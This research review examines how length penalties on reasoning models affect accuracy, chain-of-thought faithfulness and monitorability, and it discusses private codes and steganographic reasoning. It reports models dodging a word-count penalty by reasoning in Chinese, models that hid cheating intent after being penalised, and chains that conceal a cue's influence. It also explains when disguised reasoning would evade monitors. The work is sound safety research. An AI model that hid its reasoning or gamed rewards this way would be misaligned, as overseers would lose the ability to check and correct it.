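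*ExpThink* divides by the number of correct responses in the group instead of the standard deviation. A correct response gets a reward of 1 if it is at most 10% longer than the model's shortest correct response so far to that problem, and 0.5 if it is longer. A wrong response gets 0. If all of a group's eight responses are correct and half are short, the short ones get an advantage of about +0.03 and the long ones about −0.03, so the push towards brevity is weak. If only two are correct, one short and one long, the short one gets about +0.41 and the long one about +0.16, so training still reinforces a long solution to a problem the model rarely solves.

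The evidence that this works better is mixed. ExpThink reports that dividing by the standard deviation again made a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses longer on all five sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was higher on AIME (35.4% against 28.8%) and lower on MATH-500 (77.4% against 82.2%). So dividing by the standard deviation doesn't always cause the collapse that Arora and Zanette saw, and its effect probably depends on the rest of the reward.

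The researchers also varied the middle level of the reward, which a model earns for a correct but long response. Lowering it makes the length penalty harsher.

| Reward for a long correct answer | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.0% | 4,636 | 27.9% | 12,019 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 | 35.8% | 7,557 |
| 0.5 | 82.2% | 1,417 | 28.8% | 5,350 |
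| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 | 16.9% | 2,781 |
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 | 7.9% | 1,510 |

With the mildest penalty, the model wrote about half as much on MATH-500 and became more accurate, although some of the accuracy gain may come from the extra training. The collapse at the harshest setting may be partly due to the length target, which was the shortest correct response so far and kept shrinking. In the first 55 steps of one run, the average target fell from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000, while the average response shortened from about 8,000 to 6,300. Some of the shortest correct responses may have been lucky guesses, which a model can't match reliably.

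### What the shortened chains leave out

Training a model to be brief changes how it reasons as well as when it stops. Hou and colleagues give an example in which a model had to answer after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Before training, it used 453 tokens to understand the problem and ran out of room before it found its mistake. After training, it used 166 tokens for this step and solved the problem. Across whole sets of problems, Aggarwal and Welleck found that their trained model scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens than a model they forced to stop at the budget.

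Arora and Zanette give an extreme example of reasoning that can be removed with little loss. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model for the sum of 1 and 1. Before training, it wrote more than a page, in which it counted apples and blocks, considered binary numbers and Boolean algebra, cited the Peano axioms, and repeatedly confirmed that the answer was 2. After training with α = 0.4, it wrote three sentences of reasoning, in which it identified the two numbers, added them and stated the sum.

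However, large cuts in response length on easy problems can reduce accuracy. At α = 0.2, the same model's responses became 83% shorter on GSM8K and 27% shorter on AIME, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.0% to 87.2%.

The penalty may not account for all of these savings. When Arora and Zanette trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with no penalty (α = 0), its responses on MATH-500 still shortened from 5,278 tokens to 3,077. At α = 0.1 they shortened to 2,536, so about four fifths of that reduction occurred without the penalty. For the larger model, the share was a little under half. Arora and Zanette traced the effect to training software that divided the loss (the error that training minimises) by the length of the response. After they removed that division, training without a penalty no longer changed the length. Any study that compares a penalised model only with the original model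 could be measuring both effects.

To see what text was missing, Hou and colleagues counted words in the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to MATH-500. Per thousand tokens, phrases that signal hesitation or self-correction became much rarer, those that signal checking became slightly rarer, and those that signal calculation and core reasoning became slightly more common. They also had GPT-4o sort the steps into phases of problem-solving. A smaller share of steps went to reassessing the solution, exploring alternatives and presenting the final answer, and a larger share went to applying theorems and simplifying expressions.

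Hou and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the core of its reasoning and drops the peripheral parts. But these figures are frequencies and shares, and the responses had shrunk to between a third and a half of their old length. So although calculation words became slightly more frequent, the model wrote far fewer of them in total. Word counts can't show whether the missing calculations were repeats or steps the model now does without writing them down.

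The remaining text was still ordinary prose and mathematics. Hou and colleagues checked this by measuring its perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts each token. Perplexity barely changed for the two small models and fell slightly for QwQ-32B. Private codes or heavy abbreviation would probably have raised it, but missing steps might not have, because a text can skip a step and still be fluent.

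Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ConPress*, measured which parts of the reasoning chain are cut. They had noticed that a model reasons more briefly about each question when a prompt contains several. Even adding "1+1=?" after a problem shortened the reasoning about it by 43% to 49%, while an instruction to be concise shortened it only about half as much. They collected the short, correct solutions that models wrote under these conditions and, instead of using a length penalty, trained the same models to reproduce them when given one question at a time.

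Deng and colleagues counted the tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model's whole reasoning chain and the tokens before the correct answer first appeared. The difference is how much the model wrote after reaching that answer.

| Problems | Tokens before the first correct answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 496 → 266 (−46%) | 374 → 178 (−52%) |
| MATH-500 | 1,681 → 1,038 (−38%) | 1,320 → 365 (−72%) |
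| AMC | 2,812 → 2,074 (−26%) | 1,323 → 455 (−66%) |
| AIME 2025 | 7,791 → 5,480 (−30%) | 771 → 609 (−21%) |

On MATH-500 and the AMC, a competition easier than AIME, the text after the answer shrank by about two thirds or more, while the text before it shrank much less. On GSM8K, both shrank by similar amounts. On AIME, the pattern reversed because the model had written little after the answer, and more than nine tenths of the reduction came from the text before it. Words that signal exploration and checking also became much rarer, but words that signal planning stayed about as common.

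The habit of checking that adds unneeded text after a correct answer may also correct a wrong one, and only someone with the answer key can tell the two cases apart. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point on any of the four sets, so in this case the model lost little by checking less.

The cuts before the answer are harder to explain as removed padding, although some may be false starts that the model no longer made. This model also learned from examples and not from a penalty, so a model trained with one of the four rewards may cut different things.

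### Why accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

If length penalties removed only padding, accuracy would stay the same as reasoning chains got shorter, then fall once no padding was left. Hou and colleagues' results with QwQ-32B partly fit this prediction. They shortened its responses on AIME from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped steeply below a certain length.

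Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that accuracy can also fall when chains are too long. For each of three small models, they trained many versions that differed only in the type and strength of length control. The controls included Arora and Zanette's penalty and another that was larger per token on problems the model usually solved. In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, peaked at an intermediate value, and then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best penalised version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response and the unpenalised version scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on programming problems. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, because its unpenalised version did as well as the best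 penalised one or slightly better.

To find out why, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and looked at the most common one. Mode accuracy, the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct, kept rising with length, even where ordinary accuracy had stopped rising or begun to fall. Mode leakage, the average share of samples that give some other answer, grew at the same time.

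Suppose a model with moderately long chains solves one problem in nine of ten attempts and a second in three of ten, giving the same wrong answer in five of the other seven. Its accuracy is 60%, and its most common answer is correct only on the first problem. A model with longer chains solves each problem in five of ten attempts, and its wrong answers are all different. Its most common answer is correct on both problems, but its accuracy is only 50%. Longer reasoning has made each attempt more likely to succeed on the second problem but less likely to succeed on the first.

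Very short chains also led to scattered answers in most of the settings that Nohara and colleagues examined in detail. But with these chains, the most common answer was wrong more often too, which suggests that the model had not reasoned enough to settle on an answer.

These results suggest that a length penalty can remove more than padding even when accuracy holds or improves. Accuracy can improve because the model's answers become less scattered, even as the model loses reasoning that had made the right answer its most common one on some of the harder problems.

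## Do length penalties make reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor?

Developers who train models to be brief may also want to read the models' reasoning to check for misbehaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on OpenAI's evaluations, list length penalties among the reasons to expect that such checks will get harder. OpenAI's summary of the work explains that limits on time or tokens give a model an incentive to reason less. The worry rests on three premises:

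1. A length penalty removes text from the chain of thought.
2. The removed text includes passages that would reveal what caused the answer.
3. An observer needs those passages, because nothing else provides the same information.

These assumptions may hold for some tasks and not for others. The argument also assumes that training shortens the text without changing how the model chooses its answers, but some of the largest effects in the experiments come from such a change.

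### Shortening carries over from mathematics

Developers usually train for brevity on mathematics problems, but most of the behaviour people want to monitor occurs outside mathematics. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shortening carries over. They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems, using three of the rewards from the previous section: the hard budget, the prompted target and the group-relative reward. They then tested the models on MMLU-Redux, which has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

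Qwen3-8B's average chain on these questions fell from 1,595 tokens to 588 with the hard budget and 382 with the group-relative reward. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 86% and 87%, respectively. When prompted to aim for 512 tokens, it wrote only 235 and got 75% right. The other two models also wrote much less, so a length penalty applied in training on mathematics does shorten other kinds of reasoning.

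A badly designed length penalty may remove very little reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (*Reasoning Under Pressure*, 2025) penalised models for the number of words they wrote and found no consistent effect on monitorability, but that the models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that counts words by splitting text at spaces would count a whole sentence as one word. If the penalty worked this way, the models could reason at full length and incur almost no penalty. The reasoning could still be faithful, and a monitor that knows Chinese could follow it, but many human readers could not. Penalising tokens instead of words avoids this particular loophole.

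### Disclosure of hints

Arora and Zanette gave the hint test to models trained with their penalty on long correct answers. Among the cases where the model switched its answer, the share in which it disclosed the hint fell from 0.622 to about 0.5, which is consistent with the concern that length penalties make reasoning less faithful.

A 2026 study from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reached the opposite conclusion using the same checkpoints (saved versions of the trained models). It used the stricter judge described earlier, which counts a hint as disclosed only if the chain presents the answer as depending on it. By that standard, disclosure rose for all types of hint as the penalty got stronger. The MATS researchers also repeated the original keyword search and got matching results, within the margin of error, for all but one checkpoint, so the disagreement doesn't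 come from a failure to reproduce the first experiment.

Both results can be right. Suppose that before training, 62 of 100 switched answers come with a chain that mentions the professor, but in 40 of these the model adds a disclaimer that it will think for itself. After training, 50 chains mention the professor and only 20 include the disclaimer. Fewer chains now mention the professor, but the number admitting that the answer depends on the hint has risen from 22 to 30. A length penalty could plausibly have this effect by removing disclaimers, which are misleading here and use tokens without improving the answer.

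The MATS researchers found the same rise in disclosure in models they trained themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, a model from another family, with Arora and Zanette's reward on about 2,400 math problems, then ran the hint test on 5,000 exam questions. Disclosure increased with penalty strength and the number of training steps. The increase was roughly proportional to how much each model's chains had shortened on MATH-500.

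One possible explanation is that the model already disclosed hints more often in its shorter responses, so a penalty could raise disclosure just by making those responses more common. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) had found that models disclosed hints more often in shorter chains. To test this explanation, the MATS researchers grouped Qwen3-4B's responses by length and calculated the original model's disclosure rate at each length. They then calculated what its overall rate would have been if its responses had been as short as the trained model's. At the strongest penalty, the change in length did not explain about 59% of the rise. For example, if disclosure had risen from 30% to 50%, the change in length alone would have raised it to only about 38%.

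They did not find out what caused the rest. One of their guesses is that when the model goes back and forth between the correct answer and the hinted one, it may be able to end the loop only by citing the hint. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained without a penalty, responses that backtracked more disclosed the professor hint more often than other responses of the same length. Among short responses, the model trained with the strong penalty also backtracked more than the original.

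Results from the hint test could have another explanation, because training can change which questions a model switches its answer on. If a penalised model starts to follow hints on questions where it has little other basis for an answer, it may mention the hints more often even if its reasoning is no more faithful in general.

Comparisons between models also give little evidence that models with longer chains disclose more. Among the 12 models that Young tested, GPT-OSS-120B had the second-shortest chains, with a median of 951 tokens, and the second-highest disclosure rate, 84.9%. OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest chains, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and ranked tenth in disclosure, at 56.9%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how a length penalty would affect either one.

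### When a chain stops giving the cue as the reason

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability with two kinds of cue. In one set of tasks, a user asked for help with a decision, and a short profile or material such as emails and browsing history revealed the user's views. The other set consisted of 150 medical exam questions, with an added sentence stating that most colleagues, or most doctors, favoured a particular wrong option. The monitor saw only the chain of thought.

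With the cues about the user's views, no trained model's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08, even though some chains were 70% shorter. With the medical cues, the score fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but the 512-token target lowered it by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues read the responses and found that a shortened chain can hide a cue's influence, in some cases because the model stops mentioning the cue. The monitor classified 6% of Qwen3-8B's responses as ignoring the cue before training, and 40% after training with the 512-token target. In one question, a 15-year-old develops muscle rigidity and a high temperature after surgery, and the right treatment is dantrolene. The cue was a statement that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Both versions of the model chose cyproheptadine, but the original gave the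 cue as its reason, while the trained version wrote a clinical argument for the drug.

The model may instead mention the cue but present it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on clinical grounds. In Qwen3-4B, the share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. One chain included "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". A keyword search would count this as disclosure, but the monitor did not, because a reader would take the colleagues' view as confirmation of the answer rather than the cause of it.

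Lack of space doesn't explain these failures very well. Saying that most doctors choose cyproheptadine would probably have taken fewer tokens than the clinical argument that replaced it. Perhaps the model mentions the user's views because it treats them as part of helping that user, but omits a poll of colleagues because a medical exam question calls for clinical reasons. Flattery can still be hard to detect, though. OpenAI used moral judgements from the Scruples dataset to test whether models disclose that they are pleasing the user, and found very low monitorability.

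According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks by penalizing chains of thought above a fixed length. Tests on long tasks, in which a model takes many actions and may have a hidden aim, would be more useful for safety. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered running such tests, but even 32-billion-parameter models could not complete the tasks reliably enough.

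### What an observer can recover

A monitor can't rely on the final answer to reveal what a length penalty removes from the chain of thought. In Young's study, a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

Even when a model doesn't mention a hint it was given, a careful reader may notice that its argument is strained. Zaman and Srivastava compared chains of thought written with and without a hint and found that the hint could change the reasoning even when the model never mentioned it. In some chains, the model introduced a false step. In another, it reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear, which made the hinted answer fit. A shorter chain has fewer places for such signs to appear, and the reader usually has no version without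 the hint to compare it with.

An observer can also ask the model follow-up questions. OpenAI tried this with the original chain of thought still in context, asking, for example, whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way. Averaged over four of OpenAI's reasoning models, the questions improved monitorability, especially when the models had reasoned only briefly at first. Most of the benefit came from reading the new chain of thought rather than the model's direct reply.

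The MATS researchers asked penalised models a similar question in two opposite wordings, so that a habit of saying yes would not affect the result. When the chain had mentioned the hint, the penalised model was more likely than the original to admit using it. This remained true when the penalised model read the original model's chains, so the difference did not come only from what was in the chains.

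Some short chains are also visibly weak. The MATS researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one misspelt word and asked for the number of spelling errors. The original model usually checked the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. The model trained with the strongest penalty was right in 84. In half of its failures, it had gone through the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors, so anyone reading the chain could see that the check was superficial.

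### Predicting decisions from shorter chains

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much reading one model's reasoning chain helps another model predict the first model's decisions in similar cases. Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculated it for seven tasks, such as judging whether a patient has diabetes or whether a bank customer will accept an offer. The table gives the results in percent.

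| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| Hard budget | 29.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| Group-relative reward | 33.1 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| Prompted target, 512 tokens | 30.6 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| Prompted target, 1,000 tokens | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| Prompted target, 3,000 tokens | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

In four of the 15 settings, NSG did not fall. The hard budget shortened Qwen3-8B's chains by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29% without making prediction worse, and the group-relative reward shortened Qwen3-8B's by 65% while NSG rose. In these cases, the missing text was evidently not necessary for prediction.

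NSG fell significantly in the other 11 settings, but the evidence is narrower than it looks from that count. The 15 settings come from nine trained models, because the three targets are different prompts given to the same trained model. Eight of the 11 falls were on the prompted target.

The shared weights make it possible to separate the effect of length from that of training. When the target for Qwen3-8B increased from 512 tokens to 3,000, its chains on MMLU-Redux grew from 235 tokens to 1,438, but its NSG was about five points lower. For the other two models, NSG differed by only about one or two points between the shortest and longest targets. So most of the loss came from changes training made to the model, and letting the model write more did not reverse the loss.

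Lewis-Lim and colleagues traced much of the loss to inconsistency, which lowers the ceiling on NSG. For Qwen3-4B with the group-relative reward, this ceiling fell from 64.0% to 49.2%. Before training, the model's NSG was about 51% of its ceiling. At that proportion, the lower ceiling alone would have reduced NSG to about 25.1%. NSG fell to 23.0%, so the lower ceiling explains roughly four fifths of the loss. It explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings. Across all 15, the change in NSG correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46).

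Qwen3-4B was an exception at the two shorter targets, where the ceiling accounted for only about a quarter of its loss. This suggests that the chains themselves had become less informative.

On the diabetes task, Olmo3-7B's answers became less consistent with its stated reasoning. Before training, the model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the rest, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. NSG on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The model still wrote that glucose was the main factor, but a reader who relied on this would often mispredict its answers.

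Whether this makes the chain unfaithful depends on what the chain is supposed to explain. A chain could accurately reflect how the model reached one answer, even if the next chain for a similar patient weighs the same facts differently. But it would then be a poor guide to the model's general behaviour, which a doctor needs to understand when deciding whether to trust the model with the next patient.

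The effect also varied by task. On the bank task, Qwen3-4B with a prompted target became more consistent, and its NSG rose by around 20 points. Qwen3-8B improved by 10 to 19 points on predicting whether breast cancer would return. Training for brevity can therefore make a model's decisions either more or less consistent.

Missing information did make predictions somewhat less accurate where a small difference between two people changed the model's answer. Even before training, reading the chain lowered prediction accuracy in these cases by two or three points, although a perfect predictor would have gained six to ten. After training, accuracy fell by a further three to eight points in 10 of the 15 settings. The worry about missing text seems justified in these cases, where an observer most needs to know what changed the answer.

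Training can also make a model easier to influence, which a disclosure rate does not capture. Cues about the user's views mostly had the same effect after training, or a slightly smaller one. But after training with the group-relative reward, the sentence about what most doctors choose raised the probability that Olmo3-7B would give the suggested wrong answer by 39 percentage points, compared with 25 before training. If the model disclosed the influence 80% of the time in both cases, undisclosed influences would still rise from 5 to about 8 per 100 questions.

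### Why the studies disagree

Differences in measurement explain most of the dispute over Arora and Zanette's checkpoints, because a model can mention a hint less often and still admit more often that it relied on the hint. They can't explain why disclosure rose in the MATS study but monitorability fell under Lewis-Lim and colleagues' 512-token target, because both teams required the chain to show the hint playing a real part in the answer.

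The degree of compression might explain that difference. The 512-token target shortened chains enough to reduce Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 92% to 68%. Disclosure may rise while a penalty trims repetition and disclaimers, then fall once it removes reasoning the model needs. The MATS researchers expected their trend to break down at some level of compression, but they could not reach it because their models' abilities collapsed when they tried to shorten the chains further.

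Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that losses of monitorability on the medical questions correlated with how much the chains had shortened relative to the original model's (correlation 0.68). The chains' absolute length predicted these losses poorly. For example, Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B with the hard budget, but its monitorability score was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

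The type of penalty seems to matter too. On MMLU-Redux, Olmo3-7B's chains averaged 590 tokens with the group-relative reward and 783 with the 512-token target, yet the target reduced monitorability more on the medical questions. Accuracy also fell further with the target, from 81% to 70%, compared with 77% for the group-relative reward. Olmo3-7B had barely learned to follow the targets, writing 783 tokens when asked for 512 and 865 when asked for 3,000. Its drops in NSG under the target reward, the three largest in the study, may therefore be due more to training that went wrong than to shorter chains.

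The chain can become a worse guide even when accuracy is stable. With the group-relative reward, Qwen3-4B gained one point on MATH-500 and Olmo3-7B lost two, but the NSG of both fell by 8 to 10 points.

OpenAI found that models are more monitorable when they reason for longer, but it varied how much effort a finished model put into a task, so the monitor had more text from the same model. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) instead varied the length a model could use during training, and found that a longer allowance may hold back gains in monitorability even as it improves performance. Both findings can hold, because more text can help a monitor read a given model even if training with a longer allowance made that model harder to monitor. A length limit during training works much like a hard budget, so the second finding also fits with the mild effects of the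 hard budget in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments.

Comparing long and short chains can also mislead because models write more on hard problems. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks. So if a model discloses less in its longer chains, that may be because the questions are harder rather than because the chains are longer.

Reinforcement learning often raises monitorability early in training even without a length penalty, so an early rise in a run with a penalty could be mistaken for the penalty's effect. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics raised g-mean² by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, and the score then fell 0.04 from its peak. OpenAI saw an early rise and then little change during two of its large training runs. The MATS researchers compared models after about 100 steps, well within this early period. The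 early rise may partly explain why disclosure increased during training, but it doesn't explain why disclosure increased more with a stronger penalty.

### Training for monitorability

None of these studies tried to repair a model that a length penalty had made harder to monitor, so the evidence for a remedy is indirect. The most promising results come from training on instruction-following data, meaning tasks where the response must satisfy stated constraints. Xiong and colleagues trained two models on different data mixtures, rewarding only correct answers and correct format. The table shows each model's highest average g-mean².

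| Training data | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All four together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Mathematics, code and science, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Adding instruction-following data at the end worked at least as well as mixing it in from the start, so a developer could try it as a last stage, after training for brevity. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this order, because those models trained for 1,200 steps in total and the others for 800.

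Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. They did not find that the answers depended more strongly on the written reasoning. A model that attends more to the prompt will probably mention a planted hint more often, but this would help less if the real influence were a bias from training that appears nowhere in the prompt. Less varied responses might also make a model's decisions more consistent and so restore some of the lost NSG, though Xiong and colleagues did not measure NSG.

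Rewarding or penalizing the chain of thought directly for what it reveals is riskier. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models penalized for chains that revealed cheating learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. Fu and colleagues tried to make a small model more monitorable, but whether it had improved depended on the scoring formula.

Even penalties that apply only to the final output can affect the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* uses the term *feedback spillover* for cases where a model penalised for some property of its output also suppresses that property in its reasoning. In two of the three settings tested, changes to the training procedure improved monitorability with equal or better task performance. The paper did not study length penalties, but a developer who penalises both long reasoning and undesirable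 answers could face feedback spillover as well as the problems caused by length penalties.

Developers can also recover some monitorability without further training, by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. OpenAI trained a series of models of increasing size and compared them at equal levels of ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could often nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation, together with any small loss of ability, a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, and one did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. A developer who introduced a length penalty to save computation would give up some of that saving by using this method.

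## Shorthand, private codes and steganography

A model under a length penalty can save tokens by packing more into each one, without leaving anything out. The chains of thought that Hou and colleagues shortened still read as ordinary prose, but harsher or longer training might produce text that people can't follow. People discussing this risk often call all such text "steganography", although much of it is not disguised.

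### Four things under one name

Ordinary abbreviation drops letters or words, as in "mtg moved to Thu, bring rpt". Readers can fill them in because they already know the language, though it may take some effort.

A private code uses symbols whose meaning only the model has learned. In the shuffled-cups problem, a model might write "F" for one arrangement and "QB" for another. Reasoning in this form is called encoded reasoning, and anyone can see that it is unreadable.

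A hidden message is information placed in ordinary-looking text, such as a birthday poem in which the first letters of the lines spell the recipient's name. The poet knows the name before starting, so the poem only needs to convey it.

Steganographic reasoning is harder, because the writer has to work something out inside text that appears to be about something else. For example, someone could use what looks like a shopping list to both hide and calculate the running score of a card game. After each round, they would add the new points to the last quantity on the list and write the total as the next quantity.

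In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) distinguish between encoded reasoning, hidden messages and steganographic reasoning. They point out that earlier work by Skaf and colleagues called reasoning "steganographic" when it was only encoded. They also distinguish steganographic reasoning from an unfaithful chain of thought, which need not contain a code.

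Someone monitoring a model's reasoning can tell when they are missing something because it is written in a private code, and can reject the text or ask for a plain version. If the model uses steganography successfully, they will believe they have understood the text. A developer could therefore notice a drift towards private codes by measuring how readable the chains of thought are, but would miss steganography this way.

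### What a length penalty pays for

A length penalty favors text that carries more information per token. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and one token from a vocabulary of 196,608, like that of Solar Open 2, can carry up to log₂ 196,608, or about 17.6 bits. Suppose a model has to carry an intermediate result from one step to the next, and the result can take 1,024 values. Ten bits are enough to identify the value, so a single token could represent it. The model would only have to learn which token stands for which value.

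Now suppose the model has to hide the same result in ordinary prose about something else. Grammar and topic settle most of what each token can be. If the writer has about one bit of free choice per token, as when "big" and "large" would do equally well, ten bits need at least ten tokens. In general:

tokens needed ≥ bits to carry / bits of free choice per token

The one-bit figure is an assumption, and loose, chatty prose might allow more. But disguised text could match the dense code only if the writer could choose almost any token at almost any point, and text written that way would not look like prose.

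Aggarwal and Welleck penalised missed length targets at a rate of 0.0003 per token. At that rate, the nine extra tokens would reduce the reward by 0.0027, and a chain with a hundred such results would lose 0.27. Plain notation is at much less of a disadvantage, because a three-digit number takes one to three tokens, depending on the vocabulary. A length penalty by itself therefore rewards terse text, rewards a private code slightly more, and discourages disguise.

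One objection is that this argument counts the covering text as extra tokens needed for the disguise, when the model may have to write that text anyway. If a user has asked for a 400-token letter, the model's choices of wording can carry about 400 bits without adding any tokens. Hiding ten bits in the letter even saves the one token that a dense code would have needed.

That is true of the letter, but less so of the chain of thought, where the penalty also counts the covering text. Training for brevity also removes the kind of loose prose that could hide a message well. The letter comes after the chain of thought, so anything hidden in it can't help with what the model must work out before it starts writing. Saving one token is also a weak incentive to learn something as difficult as choosing words that serve two purposes at once.

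If cover text carries no penalty, a model therefore loses nothing by disguising its reasoning, but it also gains little. A reward for readable text would not change this, because the model can earn it more easily by writing plainly. Disguise becomes the best option only when plain reasoning loses reward for what it reveals and a private code loses reward for being unreadable.

| Form of reasoning | Tokens for ten bits | Loses reward if text must be readable? | Loses reward if a monitor penalises the content? |
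|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or abbreviated | 1 to 3 | No | Yes |
| Private code | 1 | Yes | Only if the monitor can read it |
| Disguised | At least 10, or none extra if the model must write the text anyway | No | Not if the disguise works |

A developer could create this second pressure on purpose, by training a model against a monitor that reads its chains, or by accident. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about unreadable reasoning, notes that in some training episodes Anthropic accidentally showed the chains of several recent models to the system that graded them. The grader had no instructions about what to do with the chains, so it is unclear what the models learned.

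Schulz and colleagues report that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. They give as possible reasons that current training puts little direct pressure on models to hide their reasoning, and that models have little control over their own chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents this lack of control as reassuring. Schulz and colleagues also found that models can learn to reason steganographically under favourable conditions, but learn much more readily to hide a message or to reason in a visible code.

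### A code invented with and without a price on length

Research on emergent communication, in which neural networks invent a code because they have to cooperate, supports the claim that penalizing length produces dense codes. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained a pair of small networks, a speaker and a listener. The speaker received one of 1,000 meanings and sent a string of up to 30 symbols, and the listener had to identify the meaning. The most common meaning appeared 13% of the time, and the rarest appeared a thousandth as often.

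An efficient code gives its shortest messages to its most frequent meanings, as English does with "the" and "of". The networks instead gave their longest messages to the most frequent meanings. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, their messages averaged 29.40 symbols, compared with 2.29 for the most efficient possible code.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Even in untrained listeners, the speaker's long messages produced internal states that were further apart than shorter codes did, which made the messages easier to tell apart. Training gave the speaker no reason to use fewer symbols.

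The researchers then penalized the speaker 0.5 per symbol. The average message shrank to 7.22 symbols, and among the 40 most frequent meanings, the more frequent ones now had shorter messages. Fewer training runs succeeded, and when the penalty was too high, the networks never learned to communicate. This is somewhat like the language models that lost accuracy under very harsh length penalties.

In another version, the alphabet had 1,000 symbols, so one symbol and an end mark were enough for any meaning. Each symbol could carry almost exactly the ten bits per token of the earlier argument. The networks still wrote messages nearly the full 30 symbols long when there was no length penalty, but came close to the most efficient code with a penalty of 1 per symbol.

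So networks may not find a dense code, even an easy one, until training penalizes length. But people couldn't have read these messages with or without the penalty, so the experiment can't show that penalizing length would turn a readable language into a private code. Language models, by contrast, start from human text, which already contains many ways to be brief.

### Abstract Chain-of-Thought

IBM researchers have deliberately given language models a private code. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) proposes Abstract Chain-of-Thought, a method in which a model writes a short string of meaningless tokens in place of written reasoning, then answers in ordinary language. The researchers added 64 reserved tokens to the vocabulary, with names such as TOKEN_A and TOKEN_B, and two more to mark the string's start and end. Between these markers, the string can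 contain at most 128 tokens, each carrying up to six bits, so the longest string could carry 768 bits.

The new tokens start with random vectors and have no learned meaning. To make them useful, the researchers built training examples with four parts in a fixed order: the problem, a written chain of thought, a string of abstract tokens and the answer. They then restricted the model's attention so that the abstract tokens could attend to the problem and the written chain, while the answer could attend to the problem and the abstract tokens but not to the written chain.

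This is the attention bottleneck. Anything in the written chain that helps with the answer has to pass through the vectors at the abstract positions. Ramji and colleagues express this as an inequality:

I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z)

Here, X is the problem, C the written chain, Z the abstract tokens, H the vectors at their positions and Y the answer. I(C; Y | X, Z) is the information the chain and the answer share once X and Z are known. It can't be greater than the information the chain shares with the vectors. A longer abstract string has more vectors, so it can carry more information.

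In the first round of training, the researchers chose the abstract tokens at random, so the tokens carried no information about the solution and the model had to store what it needed in the vectors. In the second half of each round, the researchers removed the written chain. The model generated an abstract string from the problem alone and learned from that string paired with the correct answer. From the second round on, it also generated the strings used in the first half. After three rounds, the researchers used reinforcement learning to favour strings that led to good responses, as judged by another language model.

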